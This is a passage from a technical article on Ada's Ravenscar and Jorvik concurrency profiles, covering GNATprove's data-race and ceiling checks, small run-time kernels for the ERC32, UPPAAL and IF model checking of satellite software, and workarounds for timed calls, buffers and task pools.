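| No more tasks call an entry than its queue may hold | Flow analysis |
| No task waits inside a protected operation | Flow analysis |
| No caller has a priority above the object's ceiling | Flow analysis finds the callers; proof compares the priorities |
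| No task reaches its end | Proof |

Flow analysis is conservative: if it cannot rule out a violation, it reports one. It therefore rejects some programs that would run correctly.

### Which objects tasks may share

Synchronized objects include protected objects, suspension objects, atomic variables, constants, and variables that never change after elaboration (the start-up phase). Any other variable must be used by only one task or by the operations of only one protected object. GNATprove would therefore report a data race in the earlier `Navigator` task, which assigns to `Latitude` and `Longitude` while the steering task can read them.

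A programmer can also declare that a variable belongs to a task:

```ada
task Navigator;
Fix_Count : Natural := 0 with Part_Of => Navigator;
```

Apart from the package's own start-up code, only the body of `Navigator` may now use `Fix_Count`.

The rule depends on which tasks can access a variable, not on when they do so. Suppose one task fills a table of waypoints and then sets a suspension object, and another task waits on that object before reading the table. The two tasks never use the table at the same time, but GNATprove still reports a possible data race if the table is an ordinary variable. Similarly, even if one task always finishes before another starts, the results it passes on must be in a synchronized object.

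The programmer can move the table into a protected object, or keep it and justify the message with a `pragma Annotate`. Because a justification relies on its writer's judgment, NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* requires peer review of each one.

### How many tasks may call an entry

Ravenscar limits how many tasks may wait on an entry at once, but tests may not reveal a violation. GNATprove instead limits how many tasks may call the entry. If an entry's queue may hold N tasks, at most N different tasks may ever call the entry, directly or through other subprograms. N is 1 under Ravenscar, and under Jorvik the programmer can declare a limit for each entry.

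GNATprove treats a suspension object as a protected object with one entry, so only one task may ever call `Suspend_Until_True` on it.

This rule also rejects some correct programs. Suppose a self-test task takes the first radio command after start-up and then signals the command handler, which takes all later ones. The two tasks never wait for a command at the same time, but both call `Commands.Take`, so GNATprove reports a violation.

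### Waiting inside a protected object

Ceiling locking depends on tasks not suspending themselves inside protected objects. GNATprove checks whether a protected operation could reach a delay, an entry call or a wait on a suspension object, either directly or through other subprograms. It also checks for calls that lead back into an object the task already holds.

The tool decides once for each subprogram whether it might wait:

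```ada
procedure Save (M : in Message; Flush : in Boolean) is
begin
   Store (M);
   if Flush then
      Suspend_Until_True (Disk_Ready);
   end if;
end Save;
```

A protected procedure that calls `Save (M, Flush => False)` never waits, but GNATprove flags the call because `Save` can wait in other circumstances. The programmer can avoid the message by splitting `Save` into two procedures.

A similar false alarm can occur when an object's type determines at run time which version of an operation a call executes. If any version might wait, GNATprove treats the call as one that might wait, even if that call never executes that version.

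### Ceilings and task ends

To check ceilings, GNATprove finds every task that may call each protected object, and every protected object whose operations may call another. For each pair, it creates a verification condition that the caller's priority or ceiling is no higher than the ceiling of the object it calls. In the earlier example, where `Radio` has a ceiling of 20 and `Log` a ceiling of 14, the nested call from `Radio.Send` to `Log` requires 20 ≤ 14. This is false, so GNATprove reports an error even if no test reaches that call.

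The comparison is exact, but flow analysis may list calls that never happen. If a task with priority 25 contains a call to `Log` in a branch that it can never take, GNATprove may still compare 25 with 14 and report an error.

The rule that a task must not end is easy to satisfy with a loop that has no exit. If the loop has an exit, the provers must show that the task never takes it. The proof may need a loop invariant, a condition that the programmer states and that holds in every iteration. Without one, GNATprove may report that a task could end when it never does.

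An unhandled exception can also end a task. GNATprove guards against this with its general checks for run-time errors such as division by zero and overflow. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* notes that these checks do not cover `Storage_Error`, which Ada raises when memory runs out. Engineers must therefore check by other means that each task's stack is large enough.

### Violations that GNATprove can miss

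The tool can also miss a real violation. When GNATprove analyzes a source file, it includes only the units that the file refers to, directly or indirectly. For example, if a library declares two tasks in unrelated files, both tasks wait on the same suspension object, and no file refers to both, GNATprove never analyzes the tasks together and reports nothing. AdaCore recommends adding a dummy main program that refers to every library-level package, so that at least one analysis includes all the tasks.

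GNATprove can also report false conflicts. It assumes that any library-level procedure without parameters might be the main program, which runs alongside the tasks. It may therefore report a conflict between a task and a procedure that the project never uses as its main program. Giving the procedure a dummy parameter removes the message.

Hardware can also change variables. GNATprove accounts for this only if the programmer has marked the variables as volatile, so NVIDIA's process includes a review of objects that something outside the program may modify.

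### Why tasks must start after initialization

Ravenscar lets the programmer choose whether tasks wait for elaboration to finish. SPARK requires them to wait, to prevent data races during start-up, and the program must specify this with `pragma Partition_Elaboration_Policy (Sequential)`.

Suppose a bank's program reads the maximum number of accounts from its configuration:

```ada
Max_Accounts : Natural := Configured_Limit
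  with Constant_After_Elaboration;
```

After elaboration, `Max_Accounts` never changes, so any number of tasks can safely read it without a lock. But a task that started during elaboration could read the variable before or while the start-up code assigned its value. The program would then contain a data race even though flow analysis had accepted the variable as synchronized. The `Sequential` policy prevents this by ensuring that the assignment is complete before any task or interrupt handler runs.

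RavenSPARK restricted what tasks could read instead of relying on this policy, which became part of the language only with Ada 2005. Shared protected objects needed initial values in their declarations, and each task had to initialize its own unprotected variables. A program that followed these rules was safe whether its tasks started early or late. However, a task could not read an ordinary variable set by start-up code. SPARK now allows this if the variable never changes afterward.

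### An account counter in four versions

AdaCore's user guide shows how much these checks establish, using a small program that counts bank accounts. Four tasks handle different kinds of account, and each adds 1 to a shared count whenever it receives a new one:

```ada
Count : Natural := 0;

task body Manager is
begin
   loop
      Wait_For_New_Account;
      Count := Count + 1;
   end loop;
end Manager;
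```

GNATprove reports a possible data race with high severity and names the tasks that access the variable.

The programmer's first attempt at a fix might be to make `Count` atomic. SPARK does not allow a program to read an atomic variable in the middle of a larger expression, so the addition needs a local copy:

```ada
Count : Natural := 0 with Atomic;
...
declare
   Copy : constant Natural := Count;
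begin
   Count := Copy + 1;
end;
```

GNATprove no longer reports a data race, and there isn't one. But the count can still be wrong. Suppose two of the tasks have different priorities, and the more urgent one preempts the other between its read and its write:

| Less urgent task | More urgent task | `Count` afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 41 | | 41 |
| | Reads 41 | 41 |
| | Writes 42 | 42 |
| Writes 42 | | 42 |

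The bank has two new accounts, but the count has risen by only 1. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which tasks run. It is not a data race, because each individual access to the variable is safe. However, the read and the write must happen together, and nothing in the code specifies that.

AdaCore's *Messages reported by Flow Analysis* labels the check "race condition", although its description covers only data races, in which tasks access an unsynchronized variable concurrently. If the programmer made `Latitude` and `Longitude` atomic in the earlier navigation program, GNATprove would stop reporting a data race, but the program would still have a race condition because the steering task could read a new latitude with an old longitude.

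A protected object fixes the lost update because only one task at a time can execute its procedure:

```ada
protected Accounts is
   procedure Increment;
   function Current return Natural;
private
   Count : Natural := 0;
end Accounts;
```

Now suppose the bank allows at most 100 accounts, and each task checks the limit first:

```ada
if Accounts.Current < 100 then
   Accounts.Increment;
end if;
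```

The calls to `Current` and `Increment` each work correctly, but another task can run between them. When the count is 99, one task can call `Current`, find that there is room, and lose the processor before it calls `Increment`. Another task then makes the same check and raises the count to 100. When the first task resumes, it raises the count to 101. If all four tasks pass the check before any of them calls `Increment`, the count reaches 103.

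A precondition on `Increment` requiring `Current < 100` would have the same flaw, because the count could change between the check and the start of the operation. According to the *SPARK 2014 Rationale*, this is why Ada forbids calls to protected functions in such preconditions.

The solution is to make the check and the update part of a single operation, an entry:

```ada
entry Increment when Has_Room is
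begin
   Count    := Count + 1;
   Has_Room := Count < 100;
end Increment;
```

`Has_Room` is a Boolean in the object and starts as True. The task that raises the count to 100 also closes the entry before any other task can use the object, so the count cannot pass the limit.

This version still cannot serve all four tasks under Ravenscar, because GNATprove allows only one task to call the entry. The designer could have a single task do the counting or use Jorvik, which allows longer queues. Jorvik also allows the barrier `Count < 100`, so the extra Boolean is unnecessary.

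The Boolean is a weak point in the proof as well. An AdaCore course explains that, under Ravenscar, programmers cannot use an invariant to relate the barrier to the object's other data. If the programmer forgot to update `Has_Room`, the limit would stop working, and none of the five concurrency checks would detect the mistake.

### Deadlines, signals and progress

*Applying SPARK in Practice* lists deadlocks and data races among the errors that SPARK analysis can rule out. Deadlock here means lock deadlock on one processor. The checks on ceilings and waiting establish the conditions under which ceiling locking prevents this kind of deadlock, but they do not rule out circular waits for signals. For example, the earlier `Navigator` and `Planner` tasks follow all five rules, yet each waits for the other's signal.

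GNATprove does not prove that tasks make progress. The final version of the account counter never lowers its count, so a task that calls `Increment` after the hundredth account waits forever. The bank may want this, but GNATprove would not report it if it were a mistake. The rule against tasks ending does not catch it either, because a task that waits forever never ends.

Deadlines are also outside its scope. AdaCore's *Messages reported by Proof* lists no check on periods, execution times or response times. GNATprove can prove that a loop terminates if the programmer names a quantity that increases or decreases with every iteration. Such a proof can rule out a protected operation that loops forever, but it does not show how long the operation takes. Engineers still need worst-case execution times and the response-time calculation.

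Howe and Michell explained in *An Approach to Formal Verification of Real Time Concurrent Ada Programs* why RavenSPARK could not prove such properties with methods designed for sequential code. Suppose a protected procedure stores a value in a buffer. A tool can prove that the buffer contains the value when the procedure's body finishes, but the caller cannot rely on this after the call because another task may already have replaced the value. RavenSPARK therefore did not allow shared data to be mentioned in the contracts that callers see. Those contracts could describe a procedure's parameters, but not how several tasks together would change the buffer over time.

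Howe and Michell proposed translating the whole program into a model whose states record every variable, the next instruction of each task and the values of any clocks. A general theorem prover could then be used to prove properties involving progress, the order of operations and timing. Almost any requirement would be easy to express in this model, but they did not yet know how feasible the proofs would be.

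## The small run-time system, and model checking of Ravenscar programs

GNATprove and the response-time calculation both examine the program, but the computer also executes the run-time system, which chooses the task to run, wakes delayed tasks and adjusts priorities. An error in the run-time system can break a guarantee even if the program follows every rule.

Ceiling locking, for example, needs the run-time system to put a preempted task at the head of the queue for its priority. Suppose a faulty run-time system puts it at the tail. The logger is inside `Readings`, running at the ceiling of 20, when the attitude task becomes ready and has to wait. A task with priority 25 then preempts the logger, which goes to the tail of the queue, behind the attitude task. When the priority-25 task finishes, the attitude task runs first and enters `Readings` before the logger has finished its update.

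The run-time system also takes processor time. Naeser and Furunäs, in *Evaluation of Delay Queues for a Ravenscar Hardware Kernel*, write that timing analyses often neglect this overhead, which is acceptable for most real-time programs but not for safety-critical ones. Similarly, proofs about a program's behavior usually assume that the operating system is well understood or already certified, according to Naeser and Lundqvist in *Component-Based Approach to Run-Time Kernel Specification and Verification* (2005).

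### What the run-time system can leave out

Ravenscar's bans make whole parts of a full Ada run-time system unnecessary:

| Feature that programs cannot use | Code that the run-time system does not need |
|---|---|
| Abort and timed entry calls | Canceling a wait or cutting an operation short |
| Requeue, multiple entries and longer queues | Ordering callers, moving them between queues and choosing among open entries |
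| Nested tasks and task termination | Making a parent task wait for its children and cleaning up after them |
| Task creation during the run | Allocating and freeing stacks |
| Changes of base priority | Re-sorting queues when a task's base priority changes |

Ravenscar also simplifies some of the remaining code. GNAT's standard library treated a delay as a wait that another event might end early. A Ravenscar delay always lasts until its set time, so a kernel (the core of a run-time system) can keep delayed tasks in one list, sorted by wake-up time, and set a hardware timer for the first.

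The standard library also ran interrupt handlers in special server tasks that communicated by rendezvous. A Ravenscar kernel can call the handler directly, because ceiling locking ensures that the handler's protected object is free.

### Two run-time systems for a space processor

With funding from the European Space Agency (ESA), a group at the Technical University of Madrid wrote the Open Ravenscar Kernel (ORK) for the ERC32, a radiation-hardened processor that ESA adopted as its standard for spacecraft computers. De la Puente, Zamorano and colleagues reported in *The Design and Implementation of the Open Ravenscar Kernel* that the kernel took up 8 KB, plus 4 KB for a table of interrupt handlers. But the smallest complete program was about 95 KB, because GNAT's compiler and the upper layers of its library pulled in code that Ravenscar programs never use. A restricted program gets a small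 run-time system only if someone removes this unused code.

AdaCore did this in a later ESA project with the same university. Ruiz, in *Mission-Critical On-Board Software Using the Ada 95 Ravenscar Profile*, compared the result with ORK:

| | ORK | GNAT Pro for ERC32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada code for the kernel's functions | About 1,500 lines | About 1,000 lines |
| Assembly code | About 500 lines | Under 400 lines |
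| A simple program with tasks | About 175 KB | About 10 KB |

The program sizes exclude stacks and the table of interrupt handlers. The complete GNAT run-time system, including the layer above the kernel, had fewer than 1,400 lines of Ada. The compiler reserved every task's stack as ordinary global data, so a program that needed too much memory failed at link time rather than in flight.

AdaCore ran its own tests and more than 1,200 from Ada's official conformity suite, which together executed every statement of the run-time system's Ada code. This is useful evidence for certification, though Ruiz reports no completed certificate. It is weaker than a proof, as the clock illustrates. The ERC32's 32-bit hardware counter wraps around every 215 seconds at 20 MHz, but Ada requires a clock that covers at least 50 years. The run-time system therefore keeps the upper half of the time in memory and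 updates it when the counter wraps. Code that reads the two halves separately must guard against a wrap between the reads, which could make the result wrong by 215 seconds. Tests could execute every statement of a version without that guard and never trigger a wrap between the reads.

On a simulated 10 MHz ERC32, ORK took 83 to 85 microseconds to switch between tasks and 285 to 295 microseconds to respond to an interrupt. De la Puente and colleagues had not yet tested it on real hardware. At that speed, a task that runs every 10 milliseconds and causes two switches per release uses up to 1.7% of the processor's time for switching alone. ORK saved the floating-point registers at every switch, whether or not the task used them. GNAT for the ERC32 saves them only when another task starts to use floating-point arithmetic, so engineers can leave the time for saving them out of the calculation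 for tasks that never use floating-point arithmetic.

Neither paper names a spacecraft that flew with one of these run-time systems. De la Puente and colleagues cite an earlier Ravenscar kernel, Top-Layer, which Kamrad and Spinney described in 1999 as part of a high-speed data switch. *On the timed automata-based verification of Ravenscar systems*, by Ober and Halbwachs, also lists a commercial run-time system, ObjectAda Real-Time RAVEN from Aonix.

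AdaCore's `light-tasking` run-time system for Ravenscar programs replaced two older ones, `ravenscar-sfp` and `ravenscar-cert`, and is available for all of the company's bare-hardware and certifiable platforms, according to the *GNAT Pro 22 Release Notes*. The notes give no figures for its size or overhead.

### A kernel as a set of timed automata

A kernel of about a thousand lines is small enough to model formally. *A Formal Model of a Ravenscar-Compliant Run-Time Kernel and Application Code* (Lundqvist and Asplund, 1999) models one in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. A timed automaton has a finite set of locations, transitions between them, and clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can wait for a clock to reach a certain value, and it can reset clocks. For instance, a task that runs every 10 milliseconds might leave its waiting location when its clock reaches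 10 and reset the clock.

Lundqvist and Asplund modeled how a kernel should behave for the operations that Ravenscar provides, including `delay until` and protected objects. They checked properties such as the timing of calls to protected procedures, then added a model of a sample application and verified the two models together. Because they modeled intended behavior, their results do not extend to the code of ORK or GNAT.

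In *A Real-Time Kernel for Ravenscar*, Naeser later divided a similar model into components and extended it to several processors. One component is the ready queue, another holds the delayed tasks, and a third controls access to protected objects. When a task executes `delay until`, the delay component compares the requested time with the current time. If the requested time has passed, it signals the ready queue to move the task behind others of the same priority. Otherwise, it signals the ready queue to remove the task, and signals again to restore it at the requested time.

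Naeser and Furunäs built a component from this kind of model. They verified four designs for the delay queue in UPPAAL and then translated them by hand into circuits for a programmable chip. In UPPAAL, a designer can mark a location as urgent, meaning the automaton must leave it before time advances. The hardware language has no such feature, so they ran the kernel's clock fast enough for each circuit to finish its urgent work before the next tick of the system clock. The proofs apply to the chip only if the circuits meet that deadline and the translation contains no mistakes.

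### Checking a program together with its kernel

To check a whole application, an engineer models its tasks and protected objects and combines these models with a model of the kernel. The engineer also has to model the application's environment, such as how often radio commands arrive. The model checker then searches the combined model for a state that violates the required property.

Naeser's *Transforming Temporal Skeletons to Timed Automata* applies this method to the rule that only one task may wait on an entry. In its example, three tasks start at time 0. The first opens the entry after 1 µs of work. The second calls the entry at the start and needs 2 to 3 µs inside the object. The third delays until 10 µs, then makes the same call. The second task should therefore finish by about 4 µs, well before the third calls. GNATprove would reject this program because two tasks call one entry,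 and a model checker that ignores time would also report a possible conflict. With execution times in the model, UPPAAL can determine whether both tasks could ever wait at once.

The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states. Five tasks with 10 possible positions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations of positions. A single 8-bit counter can multiply that by 256, to 25.6 million, and every further variable or clock multiplies it again.

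Ravenscar limits this growth. The number of tasks is fixed, priorities rule out many orders of execution, and the model needs no entry queues because at most one task waits on each entry. Howe and Michell add that if tasks share data only through protected objects, preemption affects the data only when the preempting task changes one of those objects. The checker can therefore ignore the many other points at which a task might be preempted.

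Preemption is also difficult to model, because a task's execution time should stop increasing while another task has the processor, but the clocks of a timed automaton never stop. Naeser therefore counted units of time with an integer and corrected each task's finishing time after every preemption. Ober and Halbwachs considered such counters but decided against them because they make the model more complex and can greatly increase the number of states.

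### Translating Ada for the IF model checker

Ober and Halbwachs worked out how to translate Ravenscar programs into the language of IF, another model checker for timed systems. Each task becomes a process, IF's unit of concurrent behavior. A procedure call creates a new process, which sends back the result and then ends. Each task's process has a priority, which changes when the task enters or leaves a protected object, and IF runs only the processes with the highest priority. A real Ravenscar system would run two tasks of equal priority in the order they became ready. The checker instead tries both orders, which can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation.

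Each task's response time comes from a separate response-time analysis and serves as a limit in the model. IF therefore checks whether the program behaves correctly given those response times, not whether tasks meet their deadlines.

They tried the method on a small program from the space company Astrium. It has two tasks, three protected objects and about 20 subprograms. A navigation task reads a position every 8 milliseconds, calculates a new one and writes it back. A command task can overwrite the position on instructions from the ground. The navigation task must not then replace the commanded position with a result based on the old one, so its whole cycle of reading, calculating and writing is a single protected operation.

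To state the requirement precisely, Ober and Halbwachs had to split it in two. After a command changes the position, the next navigation cycle must read the new value. That alone would allow the program to delay a command for many cycles, so they added a second property, that the command must take effect by the end of the current cycle. The first property held in every version they checked. The second depended on the minimum separation that the command task enforces:

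| Minimum separation | Shortest gap between arriving commands | Commands take effect in time | States searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1 ms | No | Search stopped after 30 violations |
| 10 ms | 10 ms | Yes | 45,332 |
| 6 ms | 1 ms | Yes | 336,487 |

The failure comes from the delay that protects the processor from too many commands. If a command arrives 1 millisecond after the previous one, the task may not handle it for another 9 milliseconds. The navigation task writes every 8 milliseconds, so it can write twice during that wait. With a separation of 6 milliseconds, it can write only once. Response-time analysis would not have found this fault, because both tasks can meet their deadlines while it happens.

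The largest search took less than 46 seconds, but to limit the number of states, Ober and Halbwachs discarded every run in which a new command arrived while an earlier one was still waiting. A program with room for only one command could lose a command in those runs. Ober and Halbwachs also planned to write a compiler for the translation but did not yet have one. Without it, an engineer has to check that the model matches the code, and check again whenever the code changes.

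### The Herschel-Planck study

Model checkers can also check deadlines directly. The Danish company Terma had analyzed the control software of two ESA satellites, Herschel and Planck, and found that one of Herschel's tasks might miss its deadline, though no one had seen this happen in stress tests or in operation. In *Schedulability Analysis Using Uppaal*, Mikučionis, Larsen and colleagues from Aalborg University and Terma examined the same software with a model checker.

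The model has 32 tasks on one processor and uses stopwatches, a newer UPPAAL feature that allows clocks to stop. Each task has a stopwatch that measures its execution time and pauses whenever the task is preempted. UPPAAL's method for stopwatches covers every state the model can reach, but may also include some that it cannot.

The task, `PrimaryF`, handles guidance and determines the satellite's attitude. These are some of the response times in milliseconds. The paper labels each set of UPPAAL results with a percentage, which is apparently how far execution times may fall below their worst case.

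| Task | Deadline | Response-time analysis | UPPAAL, 0% | UPPAAL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PrimaryF` | 59.6 | 65.5 | 54.1 | 58.6 |
| `Obt_P` | 100 | 74.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| `SecondaryF_2` | 230.2 | 204.1 | 154.6 | 165.1 |
| `Bkgnd_P` | 250 | 154.1 | 15.0 | 147.2 |

In the UPPAAL model, all 32 tasks meet their deadlines, including `PrimaryF`. The response times are lower than Terma's because the model includes when each task starts and which locks it uses. For example, `Obt_P` starts at the beginning of a 250-millisecond cycle and finishes before `PrimaryF` starts at 20 milliseconds. Terma's higher figure presumably allows for the two starting together. Terma's analysis also counted blocking that may never happen.

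With fixed execution times, the model has only one possible sequence of steps, which is very long. At first, UPPAAL ran out of memory within minutes because it stored the states it had visited. Mikučionis and colleagues then used a method that discards states once the search has moved past them, and the check took 112 seconds on a laptop.

They present the result as a proof that every task meets its deadline, but fixed execution times are not always the worst case. Suppose the planner runs from 0 to 5 milliseconds, and the attitude task becomes ready at 5 and starts at once. If the planner finishes at 4 instead, a waiting logger can start and spend 4 milliseconds in a shared object. The attitude task then has to wait until 8, so the planner's early finish delays it by 3 milliseconds. Response-time analysis covers this case through its blocking term, but a model in which the planner always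 takes 5 milliseconds does not.

The 10% column suggests that this matters for Herschel. The response time of `Bkgnd_P`, the lowest-priority task, rises almost tenfold, and `PrimaryF` has only 1 millisecond to spare. Execution times can fall much more than 10% below their calculated bounds, as the ESP32-C6 benchmarks showed.

The model also depended on incomplete data. Mikučionis and colleagues did not know exactly when tasks took their locks, so they chose the times arbitrarily, and they had no lock information for 14 tasks. The paper lists an execution time of 0.2 milliseconds for an interrupt handler called `SwCyc_CycStartIsr`, but the model uses 0.02, apparently because of a slip. As a result, UPPAAL's response time for the handler, 0.103 milliseconds, is shorter than its listed execution time. UPPAAL could not detect the discrepancy, which is probably too small to affect `PrimaryF`.

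The satellite software did not follow Ravenscar's rules, and Mikučionis and colleagues never mention the profile. They describe tasks that suspend themselves while holding locks, which Ravenscar treats as an error inside a protected object. `PrimaryF` holds one lock for 1.6 milliseconds and is suspended for 1.2 of them, waiting for hardware. The software ran on a general real-time operating system, RTEMS, and some of its tasks used priority inheritance instead of ceilings. To fit the profile, the software's designers would have had to split tasks like `PrimaryF` at each wait for hardware, which would also have simplified response-time analysis.

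## Programs that do not fit Ravenscar, and what Jorvik restores

Some programs need a task to stop waiting after a set time, or need the number of tasks to vary over time. Ravenscar supports neither directly. Programmers can often get a similar effect with the remaining features, but the code is longer and easier to get wrong. Jorvik restores some of the missing features but still forbids timed calls and run-time task creation.

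### A call that gives up after a time

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its radio link should stop waiting for commands and fly in a circle. In full Ada, the command handler can limit its wait:

```ada
select
   Commands.Take (C);
   Link_Lost := False;
or
   delay until Limit;
   Link_Lost := True;
end select;
```

Ravenscar forbids this statement. Burns and colleagues replace it with an extra task that works like an alarm clock. In a version of their code adapted to the radio, `Commands` has a new procedure, `Give_Up`, and `Take` has a new parameter that reports why the wait ended:

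```ada
protected body Commands is
   entry Take (C : out Command; Link_Lost : out Boolean)
      when Released is
   begin
      C         := Stored;
      Link_Lost := Timed_Out;
      Released  := False;
   end Take;

   procedure Put (New_Command : in Command) is
   begin
      Stored    := New_Command;
      Timed_Out := False;
      Released  := True;
   end Put;

   procedure Give_Up is
   begin
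      if Take'Count = 1 then   --  a task is waiting on Take
         Timed_Out := True;
         Released  := True;
      end if;
   end Give_Up;
end Commands;
```

A second protected object, `Alarm`, passes the time limit to the extra task. Its procedure `Set` stores a time, and its entry `Wait` returns that time to the task:

```ada
task body Timer is
   Limit : Time;
begin
   loop
      Alarm.Wait (Limit);
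      delay until Limit;
      Commands.Give_Up;
   end loop;
end Timer;
```

The handler then makes two calls:

```ada
Alarm.Set (Limit);
Commands.Take (C, Link_Lost);
```

The select statement takes seven lines, while the complete Ravenscar version in the guide takes nearly 60. Full Ada would need fewer than 20 of those lines for the protected object. The timer task also waits twice in each cycle, so it does not fit the simple timing model.

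The two versions behave differently, although Burns and colleagues describe them as identical in function. Suppose the handler allows 2 seconds for each command. It starts waiting at 0 seconds, receives a command at 0.5, carries it out, and at 1 second sets the alarm for 3 and waits again. Nothing has canceled the first alarm, so the timer task wakes at 2 seconds, finds the handler waiting and ends the wait. The program reports a lost link after waiting 1 second instead of 2.

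The alarm can also go off too soon to have any effect. Suppose the timer task has a higher priority than the handler, and other tasks preempt the handler between its two calls until the limit has passed. The timer task calls `Give_Up`, which does nothing because no task is waiting yet. The handler then calls `Take` with no alarm set and waits forever if the link is down.

A programmer can repair both faults by numbering the calls, though this makes the code longer still. `Give_Up` must ignore an alarm that belongs to an earlier call, and record an alarm that goes off before the call it belongs to has begun.

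### A buffer between two tasks

Suppose a telemetry task puts messages into a buffer with room for eight, and a radio task takes them out. The telemetry task must wait when the buffer is full, and the radio task must wait when it is empty. The usual design is a protected object with two entries, but Ravenscar allows only one entry per protected object.

Burns and colleagues use a protected object without entries to guard the data, and two suspension objects for the waiting. The object's operations never wait. They report whether they succeeded, and an ordinary procedure outside the object does the rest:

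```ada
Has_Room, Has_Message : Suspension_Object;

procedure Take_Message (M : out Message) is
   Done : Boolean;
begin
   Store.Take (M, Done);
   if not Done then
      Suspend_Until_True (Has_Message);
      Store.Take (M, Done);
   end if;
   Set_True (Has_Room);
end Take_Message;
```

A matching procedure, `Put_Message`, waits for `Has_Room` and sets `Has_Message`. A comment in the guide states that the second attempt must succeed. It can fail, because a suspension object stays True until a task waits on it:

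| Step | What happens | Messages left | `Has_Message` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry task puts a message | The buffer accepts it | 1 | True |
| Radio task takes a message | It succeeds without waiting | 0 | True |
| Radio task takes another | The first attempt fails, the wait ends at once, and the second attempt fails | 0 | False |

In the last step, `Take_Message` returns without a message, and the radio may transmit whatever `M` contains. The same fault in `Put_Message` is worse, because an old `Has_Room` signal can make the procedure return without storing its message. The message is then lost, and no exception is raised.

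A loop solves the problem:

```ada
loop
   Store.Take (M, Done);
   exit when Done;
   Suspend_Until_True (Has_Message);
end loop;
```

An old signal now causes only one extra attempt. But at most one sender and one receiver can wait at a time, because each suspension object allows only one waiting task.

A programmer needs two protected objects, each with one entry, to let two tasks wait for the same event. The guide's method of releasing two tasks together uses this arrangement, and one object calls the other to check that the other object's task is also waiting. The ceilings must allow this nested call, and each additional task would need another object and another check.

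### Tasks that come and go

Ravenscar rejects a program that creates a tracking task for each new aircraft. The standard substitute is a pool of tasks that exist from the start and sleep until the program needs them:

```ada
type Slot is range 1 .. 20;
Start : array (Slot) of Suspension_Object;

task type Tracker (Number : Slot);

task body Tracker is
   Next : Time;
begin
   loop
      Suspend_Until_True (Start (Number));
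      Next := Clock;
      while Radar.In_Range (Number) loop
         Update_Track (Number);
         Next := Next + Milliseconds (100);
         delay until Next;
      end loop;
   end loop;
end Tracker;
```

The program declares twenty trackers at library level. When an aircraft appears, another task picks a free tracker and sets its suspension object. The program must also record which trackers are free and have a rule for handling a twenty-first aircraft. A program that creates tasks as needed doesn't need such a rule until it runs out of memory or processor time.

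The program has to reserve resources for the whole pool even when there is nothing to track. If each of the twenty trackers needs a 16 KB stack, the program reserves 320 KB. Burns and colleagues suggest pools for programs that do not need static timing analysis. An engineer can still find a bound for these trackers, because each one always leaves at least 100 milliseconds between updates, but the calculation has to count all twenty as active. If an update takes 2 milliseconds, that comes to 40% of the processor.

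Similar methods deal with mode changes, such as the change from cruising to landing. In full Ada, the program could raise the route planner's priority for the landing. Under Ravenscar, it can have two planners, perhaps with priority 10 for cruising and 18 for landing, and signal only the one for the current mode. The cruise planner may still be finishing when the landing planner starts, so the timing analysis has to cover the overlap. For interrupts, the program uses one handler with a `case` statement that selects the action, instead of attaching a different handler in each mode.

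An entry can replace a requeue by returning a status to its caller, which then makes the second call itself. Another task might intervene between the two calls, so Burns and colleagues consider the method free of race conditions only if each entry has a single calling task.

### Complexity moved into the application

According to AdaCore, the main objection to imitating a forbidden feature is that it moves complexity into the application, where engineers have to analyze it. The programmer writes a special version of something that the run-time system would otherwise have provided.

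The timeout and buffer examples support this objection. Specialists in the profile published them as models for other programmers, yet both fail when events occur in certain orders, which a test could easily miss. A compiler vendor has to get timed calls right only once and can test them against Ada's official conformity suite. They then get further testing through use in every customer's program, while code written for one application gets much less scrutiny.

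Handling timeouts in the program instead of the run-time system can still be worthwhile. A run-time system that supports timed calls has to handle them in combination with its other features, and the certification evidence must cover all that code. A program with a single timeout adds only a few dozen lines to handle that one case. With ten different workarounds, the added code may outweigh the benefit, and AdaCore accepts that at some point it is a reason not to use the profile.

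AdaCore's reply to the objection is a maxim: a program that cannot reasonably be expressed in the subset "isn't a Ravenscar application". Burns and colleagues similarly warn against bringing back forbidden features through programming tricks. The maxim may sound like an evasion, but it can lead to a better design. For example, the uncrewed aircraft doesn't need a timed call. `Commands.Put` can record when each command arrives, and a periodic task can check the time of the latest one:

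```ada
loop
   delay until Next;
   if Clock - Commands.Last_Arrival > Seconds (2) then
      Fly_In_Circle;
   end if;
   Next := Next + Milliseconds (100);
end loop;
```

This task detects a lost link late, by up to 100 milliseconds plus its own response time, but it has no alarm to cancel and follows the standard periodic pattern.

The maxim is less helpful when no such redesign exists. AdaCore admits that it is hard to define when a program "genuinely requires" a forbidden feature, but suggests that a larger subset may be appropriate for programs that do. A project that also needs certification at the highest level would have to find a run-time system that supports the larger subset and can be certified at that level.

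### The exact difference between the profiles

Jorvik keeps Ravenscar's three policies and 19 of its 26 restrictions. The Ada Reference Manual lists the other seven, of which Jorvik removes six and weakens one:

| Ravenscar restriction | In Jorvik | What programs can now do |
|---|---|---|
| `Max_Protected_Entries => 1` | Removed | Give a protected object several entries |
| `Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 1` | Removed | Let several tasks wait on one entry |
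| `Simple_Barriers` | Replaced by `Pure_Barriers` | Use comparisons and logical operators in barriers |
| `No_Relative_Delay` | Removed | Use `delay` as well as `delay until` |
| `No_Dependence => Ada.Calendar` | Removed | Use dates and times of day |
| `No_Dependence => Ada.Synchronous_Barriers` | Removed | Hold a group of tasks until all have arrived |
| `No_Implicit_Heap_Allocations` | Removed | Use operations for which the compiler takes heap memory |

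Jorvik keeps the bans on select statements, requeue, abort, task entries and task creation, so a Jorvik program that needs a timed call or a changing number of tasks must use the same substitutes as a Ravenscar program.

Any unit that meets Ravenscar's rules also meets Jorvik's, so a project can switch to Jorvik by changing one word in the profile line, though the program may then behave differently. If a second task tries to wait on an entry, Ravenscar raises `Program_Error`, but Jorvik lets the task join the queue, so a mistake that used to raise an exception may now only make a task wait longer.

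The new barrier rule allows much more than a stored Boolean but still excludes anything that could change a variable, raise an exception or call itself:

```ada
when Count < 8                            --  accepted
when Count > 0 and then not Radio_Off     --  accepted
when Put'Count >= 3 or else Flush         --  accepted
when Used + Reserved < 8                  --  rejected: addition
when not Is_Full                          --  rejected: function call
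when Slots (Current).Free                 --  rejected: variable index
```

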